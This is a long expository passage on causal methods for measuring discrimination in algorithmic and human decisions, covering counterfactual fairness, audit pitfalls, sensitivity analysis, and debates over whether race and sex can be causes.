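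The researchers prove that, for almost every possible population, a policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness is strongly Pareto dominated. This means that the college could adopt another policy, with no more places, that every one of these stakeholders would prefer. "Almost every" has a technical meaning here: the exceptions are so special that a slight change in the population would normally remove them. The result also covers:

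- path-specific fairness, which blocks only chosen routes from race to the decision;
- counterfactual equalized odds, which requires equal admission rates across races among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not;
- conditional principal fairness, which requires equal rates among applicants who share certain features and whose chances of graduating would respond to admission in the same way.

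In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the college could have had more graduates and more students from the underrepresented group by dropping any of these constraints. A fourth criterion, counterfactual predictive parity, requires that the same share of rejected applicants in each group would have graduated if admitted. The general theorem doesn't cover this criterion, but in the simulation the college could also have increased both numbers by dropping it.

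Counterfactual fairness required the college to admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their race or test score. Path-specific fairness did the same when it compared applicants with identical records, even though it blocked only the route from race through educational opportunities to test scores.

The proof starts with the applicants who have the best chance of admission, say 90 percent. To be fair to them, the college must give them the same average chance across all the scores they might have had as members of the other group. No score gives a chance above 90 percent, so the average is 90 percent only if each of those scores gives a 90 percent chance. If any score was possible for them, everyone in the other group has a 90 percent chance. Making the same comparison in reverse shows that everyone in the first group has a 90 percent chance too. The college has too few places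 for that, so it must lower everyone's chance equally. If the records also included age, and race did not affect age, the college could admit people by age but still not by test score.

This argument fails if race shifts every score by a fixed amount. In the law school example the shift is 6 points, so cut-offs of 75 for group 0 and 69 for group 1 are counterfactually fair, and the applicant with 70 points gets in. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform shifts to be rare, since race probably affects different people's scores by different amounts. Many of the simplest illustrations of counterfactual fairness, including the one above, assume a uniform shift, so the problem doesn't appear in them.

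The class of stakeholders is broad, but it leaves out anyone who values equal treatment for its own sake or thinks that graduation rates result from unfair treatment. In response to complaints about efficiency, Silva also separates predictions from decisions. A college could make its predictions counterfactually fair and then consider other goals when it admits people. The theorem concerns final decisions, so it does not directly apply to such a college, but the college would still give up information about who is likely to graduate.

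### Designing a policy and examining a decision

The theorem is a strong reason not to impose counterfactual fairness on every admissions policy, but a much weaker reason not to use the criterion to examine past decisions. An auditor can ask what would have happened to an applicant without having to equalise anyone's chances. In the Berkeley model, the auditor could trace some women's rejections to their choice of department, and the university could respond without holding a lottery.

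The salary example is a bigger problem for this diagnostic use, because a decision can pass the test when two large effects of the attribute cancel out. Passing therefore does not rule out direct discrimination. If the causal model is right and the imagined change of race or sex makes sense, failing shows that the attribute made a difference, but the auditor still has to find the causal path by which it did.

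The auditor also needs to know more than the earlier methods required. Records and a causal graph can be enough to split an average gap, but Plečko and Bareinboim prove that effects on a particular person, or on people who share the same mediators, are generally not identifiable even with the complete graph. For the applicant with 70 points, the graph shows that race may have affected her grades and her test score. But whether she would have reached 75 depends on the equations, and different equations can fit the same records.

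## What data alone cannot show

The same records can fit more than one causal explanation, even when the question is about whole groups. Suppose that 40 percent of the women and 80 percent of the men who apply to a company hold a professional certificate. The company hires 60 percent of the certificate holders and 20 percent of the others, regardless of sex. It therefore hires 36 percent of the women and 52 percent of the men, a gap of 16 percentage points.

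One analyst concludes that the company looks only at the certificate, so the whole hiring gap between women and men is indirect. A colleague thinks that the company ignores the certificate and judges aptitude, which nobody records. On this view, the company and the examiners who award the certificate have the same bias, and both set the cutoff at the top 40 percent of aptitude for women and the top 80 percent for men. The company then hires 60 percent of the people above the cutoff for their sex and 20 percent of those below it, so the colleague considers the whole gap direct.

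Both accounts fit every number in the records, but they imply different remedies. Giving every woman a certificate would raise the women's hiring rate to 60 percent if the first analyst is right, but would have no effect on it if the colleague is right.

The ambiguity arises because aptitude, a hidden factor, affects both the mediator and the decision. Plečko and Bareinboim give two models with the same causal graph but indirect effects of 28 and 4 percentage points. In both models, an unrecorded factor, U_WY, affects the mediator W and the outcome Y, but the outcome depends mostly on W in one model and mostly on U_WY in the other. They present the two models as producing identical data, but the printed equations give outcome rates of 33 and 71 percent for the two groups in one model, and 39 and 63 percent in the other. The certificate example makes the same point with numbers that do match.

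*Causal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Confounders* (2021) notes that even randomised experiments cannot separate direct from indirect effects if researchers cannot randomise the mediator. The standard fairness model, which *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) also uses, avoids this problem only by assuming there are no hidden confounders.

### The theorem and its two graphs

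Observational criteria, such as demographic parity and equalized odds, cannot generally reveal whether a protected attribute influences a predictor through a causal path that nobody has accepted as justified. Kilbertus and colleagues prove this even for the most accurate predictor and the most accurate predictor that satisfies equalized odds.

The proof uses a pair of examples from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. In a version about lending, A is +1 for one group and −1 for the other, and the groups are equally large. There are two possible explanations for who repays:

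- **Income.** Group membership affects income, and income alone determines the chance of repayment, which is 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × income)) on a suitable scale. The best score is simply income.
- **Profiling.** Group membership affects whether someone is a reliable payer by some other route. Reliability then affects the person's financial record, which equals 1 for reliable payers and −1 for the rest, plus random noise. The best score is the record plus A, so it adds a point for one group and subtracts a point for the other.

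Hardt and colleagues choose the distribution of income so that it exactly matches the distribution of the record plus A. In both cases, about 88 percent of one group and 12 percent of the other repay, and a table of group, repayment and score looks the same. Someone in the favoured group with a score of 1.5 might have an income of 1.5, or a record of 0.5 and a bonus point, in which case a member of the other group with the same record would score −0.5.

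A reader who accepts income as a legitimate reason will object only to profiling, but any measure calculated from the table has the same value under both explanations. Adding income and the financial record to the table doesn't help, because income always equals the record plus A. To choose between the explanations, the analyst needs to know how these quantities arise.

The theorem includes the word "generally" because data can sometimes rule out a graph. The two graphs here imply different patterns of independence, and they produce the same data only because of an exact numerical coincidence. Analysts often assume that such coincidences don't happen, an assumption called faithfulness. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that people who design predictors naturally create these coincidences, for instance by making two influences cancel.

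### Controlling for too little

Most discrimination studies compare people who match on recorded characteristics, and the result can depend on which characteristics are used. For example, a lender might approve 90 percent of applicants with a good payment history and 30 percent of those with a poor one, regardless of race. If 80 percent of White applicants and 50 percent of Black applicants have a good history, the lender approves 78 percent of White applicants and 60 percent of Black applicants. The lender treats applicants with the same history alike, but an analyst without the payment histories sees an 18-point gap and may mistake it for direct discrimination, an error statisticians call omitted-variable bias.

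### Controlling for too much

Adding every available variable can cause the opposite error. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered a company that required a high school diploma for promotion, although the diploma had little to do with job performance. Suppose such a company promotes half of the diploma holders of each race and nobody else. If 60 percent of its White employees and 20 percent of its Black employees have diplomas, it promotes 30 percent of its White employees and 10 percent of its Black employees. Yet there is no racial gap in promotion rates among employees with diplomas or among those without them.

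An analyst who controls for the diploma would therefore find no disparity, even though the diploma rule is the problem. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) follows the legal scholar Ian Ayres in calling this included-variable bias. The comparison correctly shows that the company treats people with the same credentials alike, but it can't show whether the diploma was a good reason to treat applicants with different credentials differently.

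Jung and colleagues found both problems in records of 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44 percent of the White people they stopped, 57 percent of the Black people and 58 percent of the Hispanic people. The odds of a frisk (the number frisked divided by the number not frisked) were about 1.7 times as high for both minority groups. Controlling for nearly everything officers had recorded before the frisk reduced this ratio to 1.2. But the controls included entries such as "furtive movements", which were correlated with race and poorly predicted whether someone had a weapon.

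Jung and colleagues then used all the recorded information, including race, to estimate the chance that a frisk would find a weapon, and compared people with the same estimated risk. Minorities' odds of being frisked were about twice those of White people. This is higher than the raw figure because the White people stopped were more likely to be armed. An estimated 2.7 percent of them carried weapons, compared with 1.5 percent of the Black people and 1.7 percent of the Hispanic people stopped.

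The three figures measure different things. The risk-adjusted figure is based on the assumption that the chance of finding a weapon is the only good reason for a frisk. Accounting for policies that vary by place reduced the ratio from 1.9 to 1.6 for Hispanic people and left it at 2.0 for Black people.

Comparing how often decisions turn out well across groups can also mislead. In an example from Jung and colleagues, a lender approves everyone with at least a 90 percent chance of repaying. White applicants have either a 95 or a 50 percent chance, and Black applicants either a 99 or a 50 percent chance. Black borrowers then repay more often, which looks as if the lender held them to a stricter standard, although it used the same cut-off for everyone.

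### Records that begin after a biased decision

Police records usually cover only people the officers stopped. For example, officers might see 100 White and 100 Black people doing something serious, and another 100 of each doing something minor. They might stop everyone in the serious cases, but only the Black people in the minor ones. If they used force against 20 of the White people they stopped and 40 of the Black people, 30 in serious cases and 10 in minor ones, the records would show force in 20 percent of stops for both groups (20 of 100 and 40 of 200). But the officers would have used force against 10 percent of all the White people they saw and 20 percent of all the Black people.

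Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) warned that researchers cannot identify the causal effects of interest from such records without implausible assumptions, such as no discrimination in the original stop. They focused on police use of force but suggested that the criticism applied more widely. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, reply that a later decision can still be testable when it is made by someone other than the person who made the first one.

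Their example is a prosecutor who reads an officer's report and decides whether to charge the person arrested. The arrest comes after the officer perceives the person's race but before the prosecutor does. The analyst can therefore ask what the prosecutor would have done with the same report if it had given a different race. Two conditions make this effect identifiable from records of arrests alone:

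- Among arrested people with the same recorded features, race must be unrelated to how the prosecutor would decide under either description of race. Gaebler and colleagues call this subset ignorability. It fails if, for example, the prosecutor saw witness statements that the analyst did not, and such statements were more common for one group.
- Every kind of case must include people of both races, which statisticians call overlap. The invented police stops fail this condition because officers stopped no White people for minor behaviour.

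If both conditions hold, the analyst compares charging rates within each kind of case and averages the differences over everyone arrested. The first condition may be easier to meet for a program than for a prosecutor, because an auditor can sometimes obtain every input the program used.

The result covers only the prosecutor's own contribution, so a prosecutor who believes every report equally passes the test even if officers exaggerate in their reports about Black suspects. Use of force remains hard to study because the same officer usually decides both whether to stop someone and whether to use force, and it is hard to imagine the officer's perception of race changing between the two decisions. Including everyone the officers saw doesn't fully solve the problem either, since a neighbourhood's racial make-up may have influenced where they patrolled.

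### Guessing race from a name and address

Many organisations don't record race, so auditors estimate it. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, uses the racial mix of people with the same surname and the racial mix of the person's neighbourhood. It gives a probability for each racial group, and auditors often assign each person to the most likely one.

Errors in classifying applicants by race can make a gap look smaller or larger. Suppose a lender has 1,000 White and 1,000 Black applicants and approves 80 percent of the White applicants and 60 percent of the Black ones. If a random 20 percent of each group is misclassified as the other, the measured approval rates become 76 and 64 percent, and the measured gap is 12 points instead of 20.

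Now suppose the method classifies every White applicant correctly but misclassifies 200 Black applicants in mostly White neighbourhoods as White. If the lender favours those neighbourhoods and approves 80 percent of these 200 people, it must have approved 55 percent of the other 800. The audit then reports rates of 80 and 55 percent, a gap of 25 points.

When the errors are random and the auditor knows how common they are, the correction is easy. In the first example, the measured gap is 0.6 times the true one, so dividing the measured gap of 12 by 0.6 gives the true gap of 20. In the second, the auditor also needs to know how the errors relate to the lender's decisions, which usually requires a sample of people whose race is known. Separating the influence of race from that of address is harder still, because the estimate of race partly measures address.

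### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

When the data can't give a single answer, they may still limit the range of possible answers. In the certificate example, another 40 percent of the women would have certificates if women earned them at the men's rate and nobody lost one. If the company now rejects all of these women but would hire them with certificates, the indirect effect is 40 points. At the other extreme, this group includes the 12 percent of women whom the company now hires without certificates, and the company would reject everyone in the group if they had certificates. The indirect effect is then −12 points.

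The range from −12 to 40 contains both analysts' answers, 16 and 0, so it cannot settle their dispute. If we assume that a certificate never hurts an applicant, the lower limit rises to 0. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) derives such bounds for the direct, indirect and spurious effects when hidden factors may link the protected attribute to the other variables.

Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a hidden factor would have to be to change the conclusion. In the lending example, a good payment history raises the chance of approval by 60 points and is 30 points more common among White applicants. Multiplying the two gives 18 points, the whole gap. If other evidence suggested that good payment histories were at most 10 points more common among White applicants, they could explain only 6 of the 18 points.

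Jung and colleagues tested whether unrecorded factors could explain the racial disparities in New York frisks, since officers may notice signs of danger that they don't write down. They allowed for a hidden factor that could as much as triple the odds of both a frisk and a weapon, and still found that officers frisked Black and Hispanic people more often than equally risky White people. To check that tripling was a reasonable limit, they deleted 20 recorded circumstances from simulated data and found that the resulting ranges still contained the true disparities.

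### Repeating the test with different graphs

Besides missing a hidden factor, a causal model can omit a real arrow or include an incorrect one. In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) simulated 10,000 credit applicants, with a direct penalty based on gender. They measured harm as the share of decisions that would change if gender changed along the forbidden routes only. This share was 43 percent with the correct graph and 1.2 percent when they left out the arrow from gender to the decision. Adding an incorrect arrow changed the result only slightly, to 44.5 percent.

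Leaving an arrow out of a causal graph assumes that one variable has no direct effect on another. Kareem and Çeliktaş propose that lenders publish their graphs in advance so that they can't change their explanation after a complaint. But a lender could still publish a graph that leaves out the crucial arrow.

An auditor can also repeat the test over many plausible graphs. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs, so Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, narrow them down in four steps:

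1. State what is already known, for example that nothing else in the data can cause a person's race.
2. Draw many random resamples of the data and run a search algorithm on each to find graphs that fit.
3. List every version of those graphs that the data cannot tell apart. For instance, A → B → C and A ← B ← C imply the same independences.
4. Fit a causal model to each graph, change everyone's protected attribute, and count how many of the classifier's decisions switch.

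The experiment used simulated data with a protected attribute and two other features. The table shows the share of one logistic regression classifier's negative decisions that became positive when the protected attribute changed from 0 to 1.

| Assumption | Average share that switched | 95% interval across graphs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 0 to 60% |
| The attribute comes before both features | 57.9% | 50 to 66.7% |
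| No arrow from the attribute to the first feature | 0.4% | 0 to 6.7% |
| No arrow from the attribute to the second feature | 18.4% | 0 to 59.2% |

Every row used the same data and classifier. One assumption led to a finding of widespread discrimination and another to a finding of almost none, both with fairly narrow intervals. A narrow interval therefore shows only that the graphs allowed by the assumption give similar results.

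Valério and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on the COMPAS data without race as an input. They assumed that race, age and sex come before the other variables and do not affect one another. Changing race from Black to White reversed 39 percent of the predictions that someone would reoffend, with an interval of 37 to 42 percent. The interval leaves out the important uncertainty about hidden variables, because the method assumes there are none. If there are any, all of the causal graphs could be wrong in the same way.

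### Graphs from language models

Language models can propose a causal graph from the names and descriptions of variables, which is much faster than consulting experts. In *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) tested whether such graphs preserve the path that a fairness audit needs. In their reference graph for Alzheimer's disease, which has 11 variables and 19 arrows, sex affects a cognitive test score along a single path, through brain volume.

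The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini for the graph in three ways, five times each. They then used simulated patient data to estimate the effect of sex on the test score under each graph. In 12 of the 15 runs, the conclusion differed from the one reached with the reference graph.

The method with the best average accuracy across all the arrows failed in all five runs. In this method, the model is prompted for several complete graphs, which are merged, and is then told to remove weakly justified arrows. In four runs, the final graph had no arrows to or from sex, so the estimated effect was exactly zero. An auditor looking only at that number would conclude that sex had no influence. When asked about one pair of variables at a time, the model wrongly added a direct arrow from sex to the test score in four of five runs, and in one of those four the estimated effect had the wrong sign.

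GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and the study examined only one path, so the failure rate may not apply to newer models. But a graph can be accurate overall and still give the wrong fairness result, whichever model produced it. A graph that omits only the arrow from sex to brain volume still has 18 of the 19 correct arrows, but it loses the entire effect. Nagesh and colleagues therefore recommend checking the path that an audit depends on, as well as the graph's overall accuracy.

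## Whether race and sex can be treated as causes

Most of the tests described so far involve imagining that a person's race or sex had been different. In a causal graph, the analyst does this by setting the attribute to another value and recomputing everything downstream. Statisticians, philosophers and legal scholars disagree about whether this operation describes anything real.

The small Berkeley model shows how ambiguous a hypothetical change of sex can be. The woman the committee rejected would have been admitted if she had been a man from birth, but not if only the sex on her form had been different. She would also have been admitted as a woman in a society that steered as many women as men towards the sciences, because she would have applied to a science department.

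### No causation without manipulation

Holland (1986) took the strictest position in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. Holland defines the effect of a treatment on a person *u* as Y_t(u) − Y_c(u), the difference between the person's outcome with the treatment *t* and with an alternative *c*. Nobody can observe both outcomes, but both must be possible. A cause therefore has to be something that could in principle be a treatment in an experiment, even an impractical or unethical one. Holland and the statistician Donald Rubin made this into a motto, "no causation without manipulation".

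Holland compares three explanations of why a student did well in an exam:

- Her teacher coached her. This can be a cause, because the teacher could have left her alone.
- She studied. This case is unclear, because studying is voluntary and an experimenter can't easily impose it.
- She is a woman. This is an attribute and not a cause, because she could not have a different sex and still be the same unit. The sentence means only that women did better than men.

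On this view, the arrow from sex to department in the Berkeley graph is meaningless. The arrow from department to admission may be meaningless too, since choosing a department is as voluntary as studying.

Other researchers reject the rule. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, count Glymour and Glymour (2014) and the computer scientist Judea Pearl among those who think obstacles to changing a variable do not affect whether it is a cause. They hold that an imagined intervention that sets race to some value is enough to define its effect. Kusner and colleagues rely on the same idea when they compare the actual world with one in which a person belonged to another group.

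This is a good answer to the objection that the experiment can't be carried out, but it leaves open what the imagined change consists of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Role of the Manipulability Theory in Clarifying Causal Claims* notes that manipulating "being female" could mean several quite different things.

Weinberger (2021), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, argues that what matters is whether race can vary independently of a person's other properties, not Holland's worry about identity. If changing someone's group also changed everything else about them, nobody could distinguish an effect of the group from an association. An intervention can also be clearly defined but irrelevant to a discrimination claim. Suppose scientists could change a future child's race, understood biologically, by editing the genes of a fetus. A job candidate who suspects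 she was discriminated against last week isn't asking about the effect of that intervention, because after a whole life as a member of another race she might never have applied for the job.

### Perceptions and bundles

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, proposed studying the effects of perceived race or sex instead of the traits themselves. The decision-maker then receives the treatment, as when a prosecutor reads a person's race in an arrest report.

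The proposal also deals with a timing problem. If race acts on a person from birth, almost every other fact about them comes later, so an analyst who holds those facts fixed may remove part of race's effect. Greiner, in *Timing Is Everything*, suggests that the treatment begins when the decision-maker first perceives the trait. A candidate's qualifications already exist by then, so the perception can't have affected them, and comparing candidates with the same qualifications removes none of its effect.

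However, the proposal leaves out anything that happened before the decision-maker perceived the person's race or sex. An admissions committee's perception of an applicant's sex can't explain why she applied to the English department. Weinberger makes this point using a graph in which race affects hiring both directly and through qualifications. The employer's perception can account for the direct effect, but it didn't influence how the candidate got her qualifications. The perception account therefore works for a test that swaps names, but it can't support an estimate of the indirect effect.

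*Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (Sen and Wasow, 2016) treats race as a bundle of elements that researchers can separate. Nobody can change the whole bundle, but an experiment may be able to change one element or measure the effect of exposure to a racial cue. Weinberger objects that a name on a résumé is a proxy for race, not a part of it, and that Sen and Wasow don't explain what makes something an element of race.

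The second objection matters in practice. When a lender bases its decisions only on zip code, analysts already disagree about whether the racial gap is spurious or an indirect effect of race. If neighbourhood is part of the bundle that makes up race, a third analyst could call the same gap an effect of race itself. The bundle account allows this answer but gives no reason to prefer it to the other two.

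### The constructivist objection

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that comparing people who are identical except for race reduces race to its outward signs, such as skin colour. She thinks this is the real problem, and that the debate about manipulation has missed it. She accepts that disguises and invented résumés avoid the practical difficulty of changing someone's race. The title refers to a 1984 comedy sketch in which Murphy puts on white make-up to find out how New Yorkers treat a white man.

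That reduction conflicts with the constructivist theory of race, which Kohler-Hausmann says most academics and judges claim to accept. According to this theory, racial categories were created over centuries by slavery, colonisation, immigration law and segregation, not by biology, and the same history made certain physical features into markers of social status. Those markers affect how people interpret everything else about a person, so two candidates with the same file but different markers may not be "otherwise identical" in the relevant sense.

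Suppose, for example, that a man and a woman attend job interviews in the same dress. An experimenter has held the clothes fixed, but the man is breaking a convention and the woman is following one. To choose a fair comparison, the experimenter must know how society treats men's and women's clothes.

Pearl has described the central question in an employment case as whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee's race had been different and everything else the same. The blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) explains that, in the constructivist view, this question wrongly treats race as physical appearance alone.

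In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) apply the objection to causal graphs. They focus on modularity, the assumption that each arrow represents a separate mechanism that an intervention can change without disturbing the others. Analysts need this assumption to separate direct from indirect effects, because they do so by changing one path while holding the rest of the model fixed.

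Modularity makes sense for causes and effects, which exist separately. A rock hits a window, and then the window breaks. But some relationships are constitutive, meaning that one thing is part of what makes another what it is. Two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule; they don't cause it to appear a moment later. Removing a hydrogen atom leaves something that is no longer water.

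Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use Catholicism as an example of a social category. A causal graph might have arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and to believing that the Pope is infallible. Under modularity, an analyst could send every Catholic to a Saturday synagogue service instead without changing the meaning of "Catholic" or its other effects. They think this is a mistake, because Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is.

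### The objection applied to Berkeley

The Berkeley graph has an arrow from sex to department because men and women tend to apply to different subjects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this pattern is part of what sex means as a social status. For example, people regard mathematics as a male subject, and more men apply to study it. If the pattern disappeared, being a woman would mean something different, so the pattern isn't an effect of sex that an analyst can change while holding sex fixed.

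In the version of the small model where the 14-point gap is half direct and half indirect, women's admission rate would rise from 27.5 to 34.5 percent if they applied to the sciences as often as men, leaving it 7 points below the men's. This assumes that the committee would still favour men. If its members favour men only because they associate science with men, and that association would disappear if women applied as often, the women's rate would instead rise to 41.5 percent, closing the gap.

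A defender of causal graphs could reply that the graph merely lacks a variable. Past applications influence the committee's stereotypes, so the stereotypes should be in the graph. If the missing variable were the only problem, adding it would solve the problem.

But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make a stronger claim. They argue that the pattern of applications helps define the category, so adding an arrow to the causal diagram cannot make that pattern an effect of the category.

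The number of people who change their behavior also matters. If one woman applies to a different department, the committee's stereotypes don't change, and the model may predict her result well. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that individuals can depart from the pattern, just as some Catholics never go to Mass. But they deny that comparing such individuals isolates the effect of the category, because the category still has its usual meaning for everyone else.

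In their other main argument, an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and probably wrong, but it isn't like rejecting women, because earlobes have no social significance. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would begin to look like discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that the patterns analysts label "indirect effects" are what make the "direct effect" of sex morally serious, so there is little justification for separating the two.

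The earlobe argument is persuasive about why sex deserves special protection, but less so as an objection to measurement. An auditor could count how many people the officer rejected for their earlobes without knowing whether earlobes had any social meaning.

An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) extends the objection to path-specific methods, which let an analyst count some indirect causal paths from race to a decision as discriminatory. These methods cover more of the ways race affects people's lives, but they still switch race from one value to another at the top of a causal graph.

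### Testing the signal

Weinberger defends experiments such as Bertrand and Mullainathan's as changing a signal of race rather than anyone's race. The experimenter takes a signal that reliably tracks the category, such as a name, changes it from the value it would normally have for one group to the value it would have for the other, and observes the decision. An ordinary intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes, which would make a name uninformative about race. In these experiments, the name is useful because employers still read it as they would outside the experiment.

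Weinberger compares this to the art market. Buyers pay more for an authentic painting than for a nearly identical forgery, and the value they place on authenticity is a social fact. An experimenter can't turn a forgery into an original to measure the difference, but can describe an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. Authenticity is still more than the label, and race can likewise be a social status without being identical to the signs by which people recognise it.

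A test can also use situations in which the decision-maker can't see the protected attribute. Grogger and Ridgeway (2006) compared the racial disparity in police traffic stops by day and by night. If officers can't see a driver's race in the dark, a larger disparity during the day is evidence that race influenced whom they stopped.

Weinberger answers the constructivist objection with one of Kohler-Hausmann's own examples. In an imaginary society, Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. Kohler-Hausmann argues that an anthropologist who studied only the effect of capes would miss the social hierarchy. Weinberger agrees, but notes that giving a cape and stick to a non-Royal would be a good test of whether pedestrians treat the two groups differently. Whether discrimination happened in a particular case is a separate question from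 what discrimination is and why it is wrong.

The defence works best when the signals are few and easy to list. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics staged a play in which a man performed Hillary Clinton's part and a woman performed Donald Trump's, copying their words and gestures. Many people in the audience reacted more negatively to the male Clinton than to the original, and wondered why he smiled so much. It is hard to draw conclusions about Clinton's treatment from this, because a smile can mean something different coming from a man. Changing the smile too would raise the question of whether every other gesture should also change. Weinberger accepts that there may be no meaningful answer in such cases.

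A program that scores a written form is closer to the résumé experiment, because the auditor can list every input, while one that scores video interviews is closer to the play.

### What a perception includes

In their 2024 article, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann discuss the perception account and object that researchers rarely explain what they think a perception of race contains. They cite experiments in which Black-sounding names also led people to make assumptions about social class and criminal records. They state that they don't consider empirical tests of discrimination impossible or misguided.

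In a hypothetical experiment, employers call back 30 percent of applicants with White-sounding names and 20 percent of those with Black-sounding names. When every résumé states that the applicant has no criminal record, the rates are 30 and 26 percent. Assumptions about criminal records therefore account for 6 points of the original 10-point gap.

The effect of perceived race is 10 points if those assumptions are part of perceiving someone as Black, and 4 if they are not. A researcher might prefer the smaller figure, reasoning that employers may legitimately consider criminal records. But that is a moral judgement about fair treatment, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state and defend it. Both experiments are sound, and the two sides could agree on every callback rate but still disagree about which gap to call discrimination.

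Weinberger had already conceded much of this, including that qualifications can also carry information about race and that an auditor who leaves them unchanged assumes employers may use them. Weinberger also admits that signal tests offer no new way to separate race from class. *Causal Agnosticism about Race* takes a more modest position and recommends suspending judgement on whether race is a cause, because race often violates the conditions that causal inference requires.

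### Which tests the objections reach

A name swap is the test least exposed to these objections. Even Holland's rule allows it, because an experimenter can change the name on a form. Nilforoshan and colleagues call the general causal effect of race "rife with challenges", but mention changing a name or masking a person's appearance as ways to avoid some of them. The constructivist objection affects only how the result is described. An auditor can report that a Black-sounding name lowered the approval rate by 2 points, but needs further evidence to attribute the drop to race alone.

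Edits to a model's internals are also real manipulations, but it can be unclear what they remove. Ahsan and Wallace found a racial feature that was mixed up with drug use and incarceration, which looks much like the entanglement Hu and Kohler-Hausmann describe in human perception. An engineer who wants to remove race from such a model has to decide whether those associations count as part of race.

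Splitting an admissions gap into direct and indirect effects of sex is more vulnerable to the objection that sex cannot be treated as a cause. The direct part can still be defined in a limited way, as the difference it would make if the same applications to the same department listed a different sex. The indirect part depends on the disputed claim that sex affects which department people apply to. An analyst can avoid that claim by asking how many more women would get in if more of them applied to the sciences. This question doesn't require imagining the women as men, and a university could try to answer it with a recruitment campaign, though the answer would still depend on how the admissions committee responded.

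Individual counterfactuals face the most serious difficulty. The law school applicant with 70 points supposedly would have had 76 if her race had been different. The calculation keeps her background factors fixed, as though they described a person who existed apart from her race and would have had the same abilities and luck if it were different. A constructivist would deny that such a person exists, and Weinberger would ask which of the many possible changes to her life the analyst meant.

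The 6 points are still the average difference between the two groups on the school's scale, and a school that attributes this difference to unequal opportunities could decide to add them to her score. It would have to defend that explanation and its decision to add the points, but not claim that she would have scored 76 as a member of the other group.

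## Deciding which causal routes are justified

An auditor who has the right causal graph and knows the exact size of the effect along every route must still decide which routes are acceptable. Formal methods take that decision as an input. In the version of counterfactual fairness that blocks only some paths, Kusner and colleagues have the analyst postulate which ones are unfair. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, defer to the law and call the relationship between race and another feature fair if a legal rule permits it. Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, write that the choice requires careful ethical and sociological thought, and that a dataset alone may not be enough.

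### Two starting points

Kilbertus and colleagues record the decision by labelling variables. The analyst chooses the labels, because the data do not determine them. A resolving variable, such as department choice at Berkeley, is one that depends on the protected attribute in a way the analyst accepts. They use "proxy" more narrowly than usual, for an effect of the attribute "that we choose to label as a proxy". In practice, a proxy is closely correlated with the attribute, and the analyst thinks the proxy should not affect the prediction.

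The labels can be used with either of two opposite starting assumptions. Under the sceptical view, a route from the attribute to the decision is unjustified unless it passes through a resolving variable, while under the benevolent view, a route is justified unless it passes through a proxy.

Suppose that race affects a loan applicant's income, postcode and first name, and that income also affects which postcodes the applicant can afford. The lender's model uses all three features but not race itself. The analyst labels income a resolving variable and first name a proxy, but hasn't decided how to label postcode.

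| Route | Sceptical view | Benevolent view |
|---|---|---|
| Race → income → loan | Accept | Accept |
| Race → first name → loan | Reject | Reject |
| Race → postcode → loan | Reject | Accept |
| Race → income → postcode → loan | Accept | Accept |

The two views give different verdicts only where postcode depends on race for reasons other than income, because postcode has no label. A real model may have hundreds of unlabelled features, so the choice of view can decide most of the verdicts. It also determines whether the lender has to defend each feature, as under the sceptical view, or critics have to object to it.

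If the analyst now labels postcode a proxy, the route from race straight to postcode is unacceptable under both views. The route through income and then postcode is still acceptable under the sceptical view because it passes through income, but it is now unacceptable under the benevolent view because it passes through postcode. The two views can therefore conflict even when every variable is labelled.

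Blocking a causal route judged unjustified can also require more information about the applicant. If employers pay people with Black-sounding names $2,000 less, an applicant's name affects the loan decision through income, even if the lender never sees the name. Under the method Kilbertus and colleagues propose for removing a proxy's influence, the lender would have to look at the name and add $2,000 to the income of applicants with Black-sounding names. Leaving names off the form would be enough only if they affected none of the other features.

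The sceptical view leads to a similar problem. Suppose an applicant's savings depend partly on income, which the analyst accepts, and partly on race in ways she does not accept. A lender that doesn't know the applicant's race generally can't subtract the unacceptable part, so it has to stop using savings altogether.

### Reasons for accepting a route

The usual argument for using a feature is that it predicts the outcome. A lender that ignores useful information will approve more people who can't repay, which harms them as well as the lender. Jung and colleagues point out that women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so an estimate that leaves out sex will overstate the risk that women pose.

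That example also shows that the argument can support using the protected attribute itself. Grabowicz and colleagues add that a company could call almost any predictive feature a business necessity, including many proxies for race.

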